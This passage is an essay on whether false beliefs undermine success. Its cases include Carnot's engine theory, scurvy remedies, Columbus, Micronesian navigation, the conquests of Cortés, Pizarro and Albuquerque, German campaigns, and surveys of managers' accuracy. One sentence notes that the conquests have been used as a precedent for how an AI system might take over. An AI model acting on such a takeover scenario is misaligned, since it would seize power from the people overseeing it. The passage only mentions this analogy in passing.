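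Carnot imagined an ideal engine without friction or wasted heat. Such an engine could run backwards, using work to move heat from the condenser to the boiler. Suppose it gets work W from an amount of heat Q, and someone invents an engine that gets a larger amount, W′, from the same heat between the same two temperatures. The inventor could use W of the new engine's output to run the ideal engine backwards. That would return all the heat to the boiler and still leave W′ − W of work. Carnot rejected this as perpetual motion. He concluded that no engine can get more work from the same heat than the ideal one, and that the limit depends only on the two temperatures, whether the engine runs on steam, air or alcohol vapour.

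In the 1840s James Joule showed by experiment that work turns into heat at a fixed rate, and physicists came to accept that heat turns into work at the same rate. Heat therefore could not be an indestructible fluid, as the caloric theory held. If the boiler supplies heat Q and the engine does work W, only Q − W reaches the condenser.

That breaks Carnot's proof, though not his conclusion. The leftover work W′ − W no longer comes from nothing, because the two engines together draw exactly that much heat out of the condenser. The sums balance, so a ban on creating energy can't rule the arrangement out. Rudolf Clausius in 1850 and William Thomson in 1851 repaired the proof with a new premise. In Thomson's version, roughly, no engine can turn heat from the coldest thing around into work with no other effect. This is a form of the second law of thermodynamics. With temperatures measured from absolute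 zero, it gives the limit that Carnot had been unable to write down:

W / Q ≤ 1 − T(condenser) / T(boiler)

With a boiler at 160°C (433 K) and a condenser at 40°C (313 K), an engine can turn at most about 28% of the heat into work. At least 72 of every 100 units of heat go to the condenser, whereas in Carnot's theory all 100 did.

Carnot's most important results are still accepted. An engine needs a difference in temperature as well as a supply of heat, its best possible performance depends only on the two temperatures, and no working fluid can improve on that limit. His practical advice, to make the difference in temperature as large as possible, was also right. He was wrong about where the heat goes, but the engines of the 1820s turned only a few per cent of their heat into work, so the amount missing at the condenser was small and easy to overlook. Notes published long after his death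 show that he came to doubt the caloric theory himself.

Engine builders were in little danger from the theory. Thomas Newcomen had a steam engine pumping water from a mine in 1712, and James Watt patented his separate condenser in 1769. They and their successors compared engines by measuring how much water each raised for a given amount of coal, a test that is sound whatever heat is made of. Most engineers ignored Carnot's book for years after it appeared. The case is good evidence that people can improve a machine for a century without a true theory of it, and that a false theory can yield true conclusions. Because hardly anyone acted on this false theory, the case is weaker evidence that people can safely act on one.

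### Lemons and limes

Scurvy used to kill many sailors on long voyages. It comes from a lack of vitamin C, which Szent-Györgyi, the biochemist in the story of the map, isolated around 1930. In 1747 James Lind, a surgeon in the Royal Navy, took twelve sailors with scurvy and gave each pair a different treatment: cider, vinegar, dilute sulphuric acid, sea water, a medicinal paste, or oranges and lemons. The two men who ate the fruit recovered by far the fastest, and one was fit for duty after six days. The navy issued lemon juice from 1795, and within a few years scurvy had almost disappeared from its ships.

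Nobody knew why lemon juice worked against scurvy. A popular explanation was its acidity. Lind's trial was evidence against this, because neither vinegar nor sulphuric acid had cured anyone. But the mistake did no harm as long as the navy kept issuing lemon juice.

In the 1860s the navy replaced Mediterranean lemons with limes from Britain's colonies in the West Indies. Limes are at least as sour as lemons, so anyone who believed that acid prevented scurvy had no reason to object. But lime juice contains much less vitamin C, and suppliers' processing and storage destroyed most of it. In 1918 Harriette Chick and her colleagues at the Lister Institute in London found in animal experiments that fresh lime juice was about a quarter as effective against scurvy as fresh lemon juice, and that preserved lime juice had almost no effect.

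For some years the change seemed to do no harm. Steamships had shortened voyages, and scurvy takes months to develop, so most crews reached port and fresh food before they fell ill. Then in 1876 scurvy crippled the sledging parties of a British Arctic expedition, which came home early. An official inquiry blamed its commander for sending out the sledges without lime juice. But the false explanation had led the navy to replace the original remedy with lime juice, a poor substitute. As evidence built up that lime juice did not prevent scurvy, some doctors concluded that citrus fruit had never been the cure. By about 1900 a rival theory, that scurvy was poisoning from tainted tinned meat, had influential supporters in Britain.

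Lind had made a similar mistake. Fresh fruit doesn't keep at sea, so he recommended heating the juice for hours until it thickened into a syrup. The syrup was still sour, but the heat destroyed much of the vitamin.

The acid theory did no harm while the navy kept issuing lemon juice, but it became dangerous when people used it to change that practice. It correctly implied that lemon juice was better than nothing, but wrongly implied that limes could replace it, which nobody had needed to consider before. Value equivalence, as Grimm and colleagues define it, has the same limit.

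Success hides this danger in the other cases. Kawashima misjudged American customers, but if Casadesus-Masanell and Heilbron are right, he kept to the distribution methods he had learned in Japan. Engine builders kept to their measurements of coal and water. Londoners, by contrast, twice relied on the false miasma theory to change how they handled sewage, first when they moved it into the river and then when they took it out again. The first change probably spread cholera, and the second helped to end it. A change based on a false theory can therefore succeed, but its supporters can't tell from the theory whether it will.

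Leaving a practice alone is safe only while its surroundings stay the same, as Honda found with the Super Cub in 1966. The navy might also have had to replace its lemons eventually if war had cut off the supply. People with distant goals face this problem more often than most, because at some point they need something that nobody has done before. They can still test a substitute directly, without knowing why the original works. Giving each juice to some of a dozen sailors with scurvy for a couple of weeks would probably have been enough to show the difference between limes and lemons.

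## Case histories of conquests, voyages and military campaigns

The navy could have tested its limes before relying on them, but someone who crosses an unknown ocean or invades an empire seldom gets a trial run. A mistake at a bottleneck step is therefore much more likely to be fatal.

### Columbus and the width of the ocean

Columbus thought Japan lay about 60 degrees of longitude west of the Canary Islands, but it lies about 200 degrees west. He also thought each degree was shorter than it is, and together the two mistakes led him to estimate the distance at 2,400 nautical miles.

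Columbus's mistake about degrees came from confusing two units. The ninth-century astronomer al-Farghani had put the earth's circumference at 20,400 miles. He meant Arabic miles of nearly two kilometres, which gives about 40,000 kilometres, almost exactly the right figure. Columbus took them for Roman miles of about one and a half kilometres, so his earth was a quarter too small. With this mistake alone, he would still have calculated a crossing of 8,000 nautical miles. His larger mistake was to overestimate how far east Asia stretches. He accepted the longest ancient estimate, then added more for the lands that Marco Polo had described and for Japan.

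Both of Columbus's mistakes made the voyage look shorter, probably not by coincidence. He had several estimates to choose from, and someone who badly wants to sail west will find the short ones more convincing. The royal advisers in Portugal and Spain who turned him down correctly thought the ocean was too wide to cross. The popular story that they thought the earth was flat is false.

Columbus knew the winds much better. He had sailed with the Portuguese along the African coast, and he first sailed south to the Canaries, where the trade winds blow towards the west. He came home farther north, where the winds blow towards Europe. If he had been wrong about either wind, he might never have returned.

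Columbus reached the Bahamas 36 days after leaving the Canaries. The Bahamas lie about 57 degrees west of the Canaries, close to where he had placed Japan, so the voyage seemed to confirm his theory.

Columbus underestimated the distance to Asia, and this error was at a bottleneck step because every westward route has to cross that distance. It made his plan to reach Asia unworkable, and his crews would have died too if an unknown continent had not been in the way. An accurate estimate would have kept him at home. But Europeans would probably have found America soon without his mistake, since a Portuguese fleet bound for India reached Brazil in 1500. According to the publisher's summary of historian Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, people of the time correctly saw Columbus as "briefly fortunate but unexceptional".

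### Islands that move past the canoe

Navigators in the Caroline Islands of Micronesia sail between atolls without charts or instruments. They think of the canoe as standing still while the islands move past it. Finney explains the method in *Nautical Cartography and Traditional Navigation in Oceania*, drawing on the anthropologist Thomas Gladwin's study of Puluwat atoll and on the work of the cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins.

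The navigator divides the horizon into 32 points, named after the stars that rise and set near them. For each island he knows, he has memorised which point each of the others lies under. He steers towards the point for his destination and allows for the current and sideways drift.

To track his progress, the navigator picks a third island, well off to one side. As he sails, he imagines this reference island sliding backwards below the horizon, from one star point to the next. Each shift completes one stage of the voyage, called an *etak*. When the island reaches the last point in the series he has memorised, his destination should be close. For example, West Fayu is 55 nautical miles north of Satawal, and the navigator uses Lamotrek, an atoll 35 miles west of his course, to divide the crossing into six stages. He never sees Lamotrek on the way, because low atolls are visible only within ten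 or twelve miles.

The bearings come out right because they depend only on where the island is relative to the canoe. They are the same whether the canoe moves forwards or the island moves back. Suppose the reference island is a distance d from the course, and the canoe still has a distance s to go before it draws level with the island. If θ is the angle between the island and the direction straight out to the side, then

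tan θ = s / d

The angle does not change at a steady rate. If the island is 50 miles off the midpoint of a 100-mile crossing, the canoe has to sail about 17 miles for the first shift of one star point, but only about 10 miles for a shift near the middle. Hutchins's solution is that the navigator imagines the horizon as a straight line parallel to his course, and not as a circle. If that line is a distance h away, the island appears on it at

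h · tan θ = (h / d) · s

The island's imagined position changes in step with the canoe's progress, so when the island is halfway along its imagined path, the canoe is halfway to its destination. Hutchins, in *Sailing the open ocean without instruments*, says that treating the islands as moving makes the problem simpler. He believes his account is adequate but cannot be sure, because he never sailed with these navigators.

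The moving islands are a poor example of a false belief because, according to Finney, the navigators know that the islands stay where they are, just as people who talk about the sun rising know that the earth turns. A better example of harmless fiction is the "ghost island". The four- or five-hundred-mile crossing to the Marianas has no suitable islands to one side, so navigators use imaginary ones. These work just as well, because the method requires only an agreed point at a known distance and bearing.

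The navigator has to estimate his speed and the current accurately. Since the reference island is out of sight, picturing it moving along the horizon gives him no new information about his position. Finney notes that in the Marshall Islands, a navigator who misjudges a two-knot current overnight can pass his target without seeing it. Near the end of the voyage, he gets some help from land-nesting birds, which fish farther from the island than he can see it.

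In 1976 Mau Piailug, a navigator from Satawal, guided a reconstructed Polynesian canoe more than 2,250 nautical miles from Hawai'i to Tahiti, five times farther than any crossing he had made before. He used the Marquesas, about 400 miles east of his course, as his reference island. After thirty days he announced that they would soon see the atolls north of Tahiti, and they reached one that night. He had never sailed in those waters, but Finney and his colleagues had shown him charts and told him what winds and currents to expect. His method falsely treats the canoe as standing still, but it worked over this distance because all the information he put into it was accurate.

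### Cortés in Mexico

A conquest counts as a success here if the conquerors reached their goal, whether or not they did good. The conquerors of the sixteenth century killed and enslaved enormous numbers of people, who had good reason to want them to fail.

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has used the conquests of Hernán Cortés, Francisco Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque as a precedent for what an AI system might do. But historians have changed their minds about how such conquests happened. The older account was that a few hundred Spaniards brought down empires through courage and superior weapons. *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (Dyck, 2024), a review of eight recent books, calls it misleading to ask how a small group of Spaniards defeated massive empires. The books instead examine how people of many origins formed alliances, each for their own reasons.

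Cortés wanted gold and a province of his own. The governor of Cuba gave him command of an expedition and then changed his mind, but Cortés sailed anyway in 1519. According to *The Conquest of the Americas (Fifteenth and Sixteenth Centuries)*, he founded a town on the Mexican coast so that its council could appoint him captain, answerable directly to the Spanish crown.

Cortés then marched inland with about 300 Spaniards, having drawn the wrong lessons from his first successes. An article on HistoryNet lists his errors. He had beaten a Maya army without realising that most of its soldiers were conscripted commoners. He thought little of the Aztecs because they had not fought him, but their ruler had ordered them not to. He also overrated his first allies, the Totonacs. When he came to Tlaxcala, an independent confederacy at war with the Aztecs, he sent horsemen to seize a small party of warriors.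 The Tlaxcalans, who were testing his intentions, responded by sending an army against him.

Several days of fighting the Tlaxcalans left 50 of Cortés's 300 Spaniards dead and most of the others wounded. Based on what porters could carry, HistoryNet estimates that he had set out with only enough ammunition for seven to twelve hours of hard fighting. The Tlaxcalans could have defeated him by surrounding him and waiting.

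After fighting Cortés, the Tlaxcalans allied with him. The Aztecs had encircled Tlaxcala and were stripping away its allies one by one. In Mexican warfare, the side that broke the enemy's line usually won, but this was hard to do when both sides had the same weapons. The Tlaxcalans had just seen Spanish guns and crossbows break up their own ranks, and they realized that a few Spaniards could open gaps for a large Tlaxcalan army to pour through. According to HistoryNet, Spaniards made up no more than 1% of the forces that eventually fought the Aztecs.

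Most of what Cortés knew about the country came from people who lived there. Malintzin, an enslaved woman whom the Maya had given him, spoke Maya and Nahuatl, the Aztecs' language. At first she translated Nahuatl into Maya for a shipwrecked Spaniard, who translated it into Spanish, but she soon learned Spanish. She told Cortés that the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, stood on an island in a lake and that its rulers were newcomers to the region. Wood (2007), in *Contextualizing Malinche*, calls her role essential. The Tlaxcalans supplied food, a refuge, tens of thousands of warriors, and knowledge of the terrain and of how the Aztecs fought, according to Oxford University Press' *Native conquistadors* (2021).

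Historians disagree about how much Cortés controlled. In the traditional account, he entered Tenochtitlan in November 1519, took the emperor Montezuma hostage and ruled through him for months. Restall's 2018 book *When Montezuma Met Cortés*, as described in Cañizares-Esguerra's review of the same name, gives a very different version. In this version, the Tlaxcalans chose the road to the capital and planned the massacre at Cholula on the way. Montezuma then kept the Spaniards in his palaces as curiosities, near his zoo. Restall's explanation of what Montezuma wanted is speculative, but he has good reason to distrust the traditional account, which rests largely on Cortés's letters to the king. Cortés had disobeyed a royal governor and needed to show that he had won an empire in return.

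The first attempt to take the capital ended in disaster. In the spring of 1520 Cortés left to fight a rival Spanish force on the coast, and the lieutenant he put in charge massacred Aztec nobles at a religious festival. The city rose against the Spaniards, and many of them died as they fled at night. The survivors recovered in Tlaxcala, and without that refuge Cortés would probably have failed.

Smallpox reached Mexico that same year and killed Montezuma's successor along with a large part of the population. EBSCO's *Smallpox Kills Thousands of Indigenous Americans* says the epidemic left the Aztecs unable to defend themselves. The epidemic certainly weakened them before the final siege in 1521, but it also killed many of Cortés's allies, and it cannot explain why Tlaxcala had spared him the year before. According to SuperSummary's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, Restall lists disease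 as one of five factors, along with divisions among native peoples, steel swords, different ways of waging war, and the wider expansion of empires in that age.

*Burying the White Gods* (2003) gives more weight to technology, including weapons, ships, horses and printing presses. It also rejects the idea that the Aztecs lost because they had a hopelessly false model of their enemy. In the familiar story, they took Cortés for the god Quetzalcoatl, returning from the east as prophesied. But Cortés never wrote that anyone took him for a god, and there is no good evidence that the prophecy existed before the conquest. The story took shape decades later, partly among young men from the old Aztec elite, whose own relatives might have faced blame for failing to foresee the invasion.

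A few hundred outsiders could not defeat the Aztecs without a large local army, so winning allies was a bottleneck step. Cortés made his worst mistake at this step by attacking the Tlaxcalans, the people he most needed. They corrected it because they understood the military situation better than he did. The campaign therefore depended on accurate knowledge at this step, but Cortés did not need to have it himself.

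The Tlaxcalans also misjudged what their alliance with Spain would lead to, though they were right about how to defeat the Aztecs. A victorious Mexican state usually left local rulers in place and collected tribute from them, whereas Spain intended to govern directly. According to Oxford University Press, this is why Spain's allies expected a different outcome from the one they got.

### Pizarro in Peru

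Francisco Pizarro wanted gold and the governorship of Peru, which the Spanish crown had promised him in 1529. He had already made two difficult voyages along the coast, where he learned of a rich state inland, and he had taken local boys to Spain to train as interpreters.

In 1532 Francisco Pizarro marched into the mountains with 168 men. An epidemic, perhaps smallpox, had killed the Inca emperor and his chosen heir a few years earlier, and two other sons, Atahualpa and Huáscar, had fought a civil war over the succession. Atahualpa had just won and was camped at Cajamarca with tens of thousands of soldiers. He apparently did not think such a small force was dangerous, and he came to meet the Spaniards in the town square with thousands of mostly unarmed attendants. The Spaniards attacked, killed a great many of the attendants, and captured Atahualpa.

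Pizarro was right that the Inca empire depended so much on Atahualpa that it would hesitate while he was a captive. But Pizarro misjudged much else. In 1533 he had Atahualpa executed amid rumours that an Inca army was coming to the rescue, but scouts he had sent out found no such army. He then made Manco, another son of the previous emperor, a puppet ruler. In 1536 Manco escaped and raised a huge army, which besieged fewer than 200 Spaniards in the capital, Cuzco, for most of a year.

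By that time the Spaniards had much more support. Peoples such as the Huanca and the Cañari resented Inca rule and fought beside the Spaniards or fed them. The Incas, meanwhile, were catching up with Spanish technology. Dyck, citing R. Alan Covey's *Inca Apocalypse* (2020), reports that the Incas captured horses and made Spanish prisoners produce gunpowder. Covey warns, however, that few people at the time left a record of the last days of Inca rule, and that Spaniards who had not taken part wrote most of the printed accounts.

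Capturing the emperor was a bottleneck step for such a small force, and Pizarro's beliefs about it were accurate enough. But the ambush also depended on Atahualpa walking into it. With the same beliefs, Pizarro might have led 168 Spaniards to their deaths if Atahualpa had brought armed guards or stayed in his camp. Pizarro made his mistake about Manco later, when he had allies and could expect reinforcements by sea, so he suffered badly for it but kept Peru.

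### Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean

Afonso de Albuquerque governed Portugal's outposts in Asia from 1509 to 1515. He wanted to take over the spice trade, which Muslim merchants dominated, by seizing the ports that controlled it. His model was correct on its central point, that much of this trade passed through three straits: the Strait of Malacca and the entrances to the Persian Gulf and the Red Sea.

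Albuquerque relied heavily on local people for detail. Timoja, an Indian sea captain, told him that Goa, on India's west coast, was weakly defended, and Albuquerque took it early in 1510 with hardly a fight. At Malacca, an Indian merchant helped Portuguese prisoners get letters out to him. From there he sent his king a copy of part of a Javanese pilot's chart, and he sent ships on to the Spice Islands with local pilots.

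His worst misjudgement was thinking he could hold Goa once he had it. The sultan of Bijapur's army drove him out within about three months. The monsoon then trapped his ships in the river for weeks, and his men ran short of food. He returned in November with a stronger fleet and retook the city. In 1511 he captured Malacca, a great trading city, with roughly 1,200 men. In 1513 he attacked Aden, near the mouth of the Red Sea, but the scaling ladders broke when his soldiers crowded onto them.

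Some of his other ideas were far-fetched. He hoped to ruin Egypt by getting the Christian king of Ethiopia to divert the Nile. That idea did no harm because he never had a chance to act on it.

Albuquerque benefited from local rivalries and from ships that carried heavy guns, but not from disease, which had helped Cortés and Pizarro. The peoples of the Indian Ocean had long lived with the same illnesses as Europeans. He attacked ports, which he could reach by sea, and did not try to conquer the states behind them. His ships also let him survive his mistakes. After losing Goa, he could withdraw by sea and try again, much as a wheel-builder in Derex's experiment could put the wheel back at the top of the track.

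Afonso de Albuquerque only partly achieved his goal of controlling the spice trade. The Portuguese held Malacca for 130 years, but many merchants moved to other ports. Without Aden, he could not close the Red Sea, and spices kept reaching Egypt. His plan required taking every important passage, so one failure was enough to spoil it.

### Expeditions that failed

Other commanders with similar men and weapons tried the same thing and failed. Because those failures are less famous, the successes look more typical than they were.

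Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men. His pilots believed that the nearest Spanish settlement in Mexico was ten or fifteen leagues away (some 30 to 50 miles), but it was well over a thousand miles away along the coast. Narváez sent his ships ahead to find a harbour and marched inland looking for gold, and the two groups never met again. His starving men built boats and tried to follow the shore to Mexico, but nearly all of them died. Four survivors reached Spanish territory on foot eight years after the landing. Columbus had also been badly wrong about the distance to a place where he could resupply, but he came upon the Americas before his supplies ran out.

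Hernando de Soto had grown rich as one of Pizarro's captains at Cajamarca. In 1539 he landed in Florida with more than 600 men to find another Peru. He had a good interpreter, a Spaniard who had come looking for Narváez and had lived there for more than ten years. De Soto used the method that had worked in Peru, seizing one chief after another to extort food and porters. But the region had very little gold, and it was divided into many separate chiefdoms, so no chief could surrender the others. De Soto died beside the Mississippi in 1542, and about half of his men eventually reached Mexico.

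His beliefs about how to capture a ruler were no worse than they had been in Peru, but he wrongly believed there was an empire to take, and skill at conquest could not correct that error. Feedback helped him little, because after months without finding gold he could always suppose that it lay a little farther on.

The closest comparison is Cortés's own expedition to Honduras. In 1524 he set out from Mexico to punish a captain who had rebelled. He took Malintzin, thousands of native soldiers and servants, and a cloth map from merchants who knew the region. Much of the route turned out to be swamp and forest, where his men had to build bridge after bridge and many people starved. When Cortés arrived, the rebel was already dead. He returned to Mexico in 1526 to find that others had taken over the government because they thought he had died.

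On the way to Honduras, Cortés hanged Cuauhtémoc, the last Aztec emperor, for an alleged plot. SuperSummary quotes Restall's conclusion that "we cannot be sure there was a plot at all". Cañizares-Esguerra writes that Restall uses the Honduras expedition to show that Cortés was incompetent when he was truly in charge. That may be too harsh, since he led some of his people through. But he did much worse than in 1519, despite having more experience, the same interpreter and a larger following. The important difference seems to be that no local power along the route had a strong reason to guide the campaign towards its own aims.

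Pedro de Alvarado, the lieutenant who had ordered the massacre in Tenochtitlan, got a better result from a similar blunder. In 1534 he took 500 Spaniards and thousands of Guatemalans over the Andes to seize Quito. Many of them froze to death in the mountains, and he found Pizarro's men already there. They paid him to leave, perhaps as much as 120,000 gold coins according to *The Conquest of the Americas (Fifteenth and Sixteenth Centuries)*. He went home with the money, but by the strict standard of success he failed, because he had set out to seize Quito.

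### The German campaigns of 1940 and 1941

The German invasions of France in 1940 and the Soviet Union in 1941 are easier to compare than sixteenth-century expeditions, which differed in so many ways that it is hard to isolate the effect of one belief. Much the same army fought both invasions under Hitler and Franz Halder, the chief of the army general staff, and both plans relied on fast armoured columns to win before the enemy could recover.

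In May 1940 the Germans had fewer tanks than their opponents. They attacked Belgium and the Netherlands to draw the best French and British troops north, while their main armoured force drove through the Ardennes, a hilly forest farther south. It then had to cross the river Meuse and reach the English Channel to cut off the armies in Belgium.

For several days the German armour would be strung out along narrow roads, where a prompt French response could have wrecked the plan. The Germans therefore needed the French to be too slow to notice the danger and bring up reserves before the Germans were across the Meuse in strength.

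The historian Ernest May argues in *Strange Victory* (2000) that Germany defeated France in 1940 largely because the Germans better understood how their enemy would behave. In German war games the previous winter, an intelligence officer who had studied the French army played the French commander and reacted slowly. The real French commander also reacted slowly. His headquarters had no radio, and his staff had expected the Germans to need more than a week to bring enough guns through the Ardennes for a serious attack. The Germans crossed the Meuse on the fourth day of the campaign and reached the Channel on the eleventh.

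Hitler and his generals were wrong about other important things. In 1939, Hitler doubted that Britain and France would go to war over Poland. During the campaign, he and several of his generals feared a counterattack so much that they stopped their tanks twice. The second halt helped more than 300,000 Allied soldiers escape from Dunkirk. After France surrendered, Hitler expected Britain to make peace. None of these errors prevented the defeat of France, because none concerned a step that the defeat depended on.

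The victory made the next mistake more likely. Hitler remarked that a war against Russia would be child's play by comparison. For 1941, the Germans planned to destroy the Soviet armies near the border, west of the great rivers, before they could retreat. They assumed that the Soviet Union could not replace those armies in time, and expected the decisive fighting to last only weeks.

The Germans invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941 with more than three million soldiers and at first did almost everything they had planned. On 3 July Franz Halder, chief of the army general staff, wrote in his diary that it was probably no exaggeration to say they had won the campaign in two weeks. But the Soviet Union had millions of trained reservists and formed new divisions from them faster than the Germans had thought possible. On 11 August Halder wrote that the Germans had reckoned with about 200 enemy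 divisions and had already counted 360. He noted that the new divisions were often badly armed and led, but whenever the Germans destroyed a dozen, the Russians put up another dozen. In December fresh Soviet forces drove the Germans back from Moscow.

The size of the Soviet reserves was critical because the Germans could not win a long war in which both sides kept replacing their losses. If the Soviet Union could replace its first armies, destroying them would not be enough to win. The Germans were short of fuel, trucks and trained men. Their supply officers doubted that they could support the advance for much more than 500 kilometres without a pause, and Moscow was about 1,000 kilometres from the border.

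This judgement relies less on hindsight than most, because the plans from both years show which belief mattered. The 1940 plan would work only if the French responded slowly, and the 1941 plan only if the Soviet Union had little in reserve. German officers tested the belief about the French in war games by having someone play a particular opponent. They also held war games before the 1941 campaign, but these assumed the low estimate of Soviet strength, so they could not show that it was wrong.

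The comparison between the two campaigns is imperfect because the Soviet Union was far larger than France, with worse roads and more room to retreat. With that much territory, France's slow commander might have had time to recover from his mistakes, while the Soviet reserves might have arrived too late in a country the size of France. Whether a belief about enemy reserves is harmless or fatal could therefore depend on the country being invaded.

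Failed military campaigns can still do terrible harm. Germany never defeated the Soviet Union, but about 27 million Soviet citizens died in the war. De Soto's men burned towns and killed thousands of people across what is now the southern United States while looking for an empire that did not exist.

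## Surveys and statistics: managers' accuracy and the failures that histories omit

Historians still study what de Soto and Hitler believed because they failed on such a large scale. Most people who fail at something ambitious move on to other work, and nobody asks what they believed. Surveys partly solve this problem because researchers can question people who are running firms now, whether or not those firms will be remembered.

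### How accurate managers are

Before surveying managers, the management scholars William Starbuck and John Mezias searched recent business journals for studies that had compared managers' beliefs about their firms or markets with recorded facts. They reported in 1996 that they had found none. Two studies from the 1970s had made similar comparisons. In one, 102 middle and top managers described how stable their markets were, and the researchers compared the answers with how much the figures for their firms and industries had fluctuated. The correlations ranged from −0.29 to +0.07, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. In the other study, of 51 division heads at one conglomerate, they ranged from −0.24 to +0.21.

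Bad questions could produce results like these even if managers understood their markets. Two managers could both know that a market grew by 10% in a year, yet one used to 3% growth might call it dynamic and one used to 30% might call it static. When Starbuck and Mezias asked executives whether their organisations were "organic" or "mechanistic", two terms from management theory, one wrote back, "Do you mean do we grow it or do we make it?" A question about a firm's sales in dollars leaves less room for interpretation.

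Mezias and Starbuck (2003) discuss two of their own studies in *Studying the Accuracy of Managers' Perceptions*. In the first, they questioned working managers who were also studying for a business degree, and compared their answers with recorded figures. According to Starbuck's summary, 35% were very accurate, with errors below 11%. Another 35% gave figures that were 75% to 100% too low, and 24% gave figures that were 200% to 4,800% too high. If the true figure was $100 million, the second group's answers would be $25 million or less, and the third group's would be between $300 million and $4.9 billion. In the second study, at a very large firm, between 40% and 80% of the managers said they did not know.

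Starbuck (2004), in *Methodological Challenges Posed by Measures of Performance*, reports that overall, three-eighths of managers had fairly accurate perceptions. Managers with more experience or a relevant specialism were no more accurate than the others.

The students' errors follow a strange pattern, though. Only 6% of students fell between "very accurate" and "wildly wrong". If they were making rough guesses about a quantity they half knew, errors of 20% or 50% should have been common. Some may have been answering a different question from the one the researchers checked. Of 70 managers, only five could match their unit's competitors to one of the official industry categories that researchers use. The others described their markets in terms like "alkaline batteries" or "Jewish inground burial". If a funeral director correctly estimates the sales of firms like his own and a researcher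 compares his estimate with the sales of every funeral business in America, it will seem 95% too low.

Other research suggests that executives are better informed. Tallon and Kraemer studied executives' beliefs about what information technology contributes to their firms. They concluded that these beliefs, though imperfect, are accurate enough that researchers should use them more.

### Whether managers needed to know

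Several scholars replied to Mezias and Starbuck in the same journal. Das (2003), in *Managerial Perceptions and the Essence of the Managerial World*, drew on his own time as an executive to object that the two had measured the size of managers' errors, when it would have been more useful to study their causes and consequences. Sidney Winter argued that very little of the information around a manager matters to the firm's strategy. On that view, a plant manager doesn't need to know her industry's total sales to do her job, just as a cyclist doesn't need to be able to draw a chain to ride.

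Maule and Hodgkinson drew on research on human judgment in their reply, *Re-appraising managers' perceptual errors* (2003). One issue they raised was the difference between continuous and discrete judgments. A manager deciding whether to hire may need to know only whether sales are rising. If she thinks they are growing by 4% a year and the true figure is 9%, her estimate is less than half the true figure, but she still makes the right choice.

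These replies are plausible, and they amount to version B, in which accuracy matters only at the bottleneck steps. But they can be used to excuse almost any error unless someone says in advance which facts matter. Most people would include a firm's own sales. Even then, a manager who knows that she doesn't know the figure can ask the accounts department before she acts, so "I don't know" is a much safer answer than a confident figure that is forty times too high. Mezias and Starbuck suggest designing organisations that can tolerate their managers' misperceptions, as well as trying to correct them.

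### Whether managers know when they are wrong

Sund, in *Perceptual Accuracy, Knowledge Calibration and Performance in the Context of Environmental Issues*, surveyed all 2,183 classified hotels in Switzerland and got 254 usable replies. He told managers that someone had predicted an increase in the number of elderly people in the country between 2006 and 2025, then asked how probable the increase was and how sure they were of their answer. The right answer was close to 100%. Official projections showed the number of people aged 65 and over rising by more than half by 2030, and the managers could have worked out most of that rise from the ages of people already alive.

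About two-thirds of the managers put the probability at 50% or lower. However, those who gave low estimates tended to say they were unsure (the correlation between estimate and confidence was 0.64). Sund concludes that most managers had a fair idea of how much they knew, although a sizeable minority were both wrong and confident.

The question may have made managers look less accurate than they were. People often say "fifty-fifty" when they mean that they have no idea, and it seems harsh to count that as a false belief. Other managers may have thought the question asked how large the increase would be, in which case 50% was a good answer.

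Sund (2016), in *A Test of Perceptual Accuracy and Overconfidence in a Strategic Issue Context*, uses the same survey to test whether managers were more accurate when the subject mattered to them. They were somewhat more accurate. Managers of hotels where fewer than a quarter of the guests were over 65 put the chance of an ageing population at 46% on average, compared with 57% in hotels where between half and three-quarters were. This fits Winter's argument, but the difference is small, and even managers who depended on older guests for most of their income were not watching this bottleneck very closely.

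Finance chiefs do worse on a subject closer to their work. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2013) collected more than 13,000 forecasts of the American stock market from financial executives, who each gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Only 36% of the ranges did. The executives who gave the narrowest ranges worked at firms that invested and borrowed more. So some of the most overconfident executives act more boldly as a result, or at least work for bolder firms.

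### Whether accuracy pays

In 1985 L. J. Bourgeois ran the first direct test of whether firms with accurate managers do better, surveying 99 executives at 20 firms. He found that firms performed better when the executives' sense of uncertainty matched the real volatility of their industry. He averaged the answers within each firm, which can hide a lot of error. If one executive expects the market to stand still, another expects it to grow by 20%, and it grows by 10%, their average is exactly right although both are wrong. The averaging may matter less than it seems, since a team that argues until it agrees may well act on something close to the average. But when Donald McCabe made a similar comparison in airlines and container firms, he found a marginal relation between accuracy and performance in one sample and none in the other.

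Sund's hotel study found a weak relation between managers' accuracy and their hotels' results. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.17 with overall performance, which means it accounts for about 3% of the variation, and 0.14 with profitability. Managers rated both performance and profitability themselves, relative to their competitors. The correlation with occupancy, which is a figure rather than a rating, was 0.11 and not statistically significant.

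Correlations of that size mean little in this field. Starbuck and Jane Webster collected more than 13,000 correlations from three leading journals, including those between variables that nobody had a theory about. The average was about 0.09, and 65% were statistically significant. A researcher who picked pairs of variables at random would therefore usually find a "significant" result on the first try. Starbuck also points out that people make their answers fit together. Someone who thinks his hotel is well run may feel he ought to sound well informed, too.

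Sund expected accuracy to matter most in the hotels with the most elderly guests, but he found little sign of this. Among the 40 hotels where between half and three-quarters of guests were over 65, accuracy explained about half of one per cent of the differences in performance, less than in the hotels with fewer elderly guests. This may not count against version B, because the population ages over decades, and a manager who had failed to notice could still have had a full hotel that summer. Sund acknowledges that any effect might appear only years later.

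Mari Tanaka, Nicholas Bloom and two colleagues (2020) used data from a longer period, comparing 25 years of forecasts of Japan's economic growth by more than 1,000 large Japanese firms with the firms' accounts. Firms that were too optimistic or too pessimistic about the economy had lower profits the following year. This is better evidence that accuracy raises profits, because the forecasts came first and the profit figures came from accounts. Accurate forecasts could still be a sign that a firm is well run rather than the cause of its profits.

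Sutcliffe and Weber (2003), in *The high cost of accurate knowledge*, surveyed top executive teams about their companies' market environment and compared the answers with later financial performance. Companies whose executives were moderately accurate did better than those whose executives were highly accurate or highly inaccurate. The reason, as the title implies, may be that acquiring accurate knowledge takes time and money that a company could spend on something else.

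Very accurate executives may have done worse because they work in quiet, settled markets, which are easy to describe and offer little growth. "Moderate" accuracy is also relative to the other companies in the survey, so the result doesn't show how wrong an executive can safely be. Sutcliffe had earlier suggested that an accurate map may be less important than having some map that gets people moving, which is also the moral of Weick's story about the soldiers in the Alps. Her survey with Weber supports the idea that a fairly good map is enough, but not that any map will do, because highly inaccurate executives also did badly.

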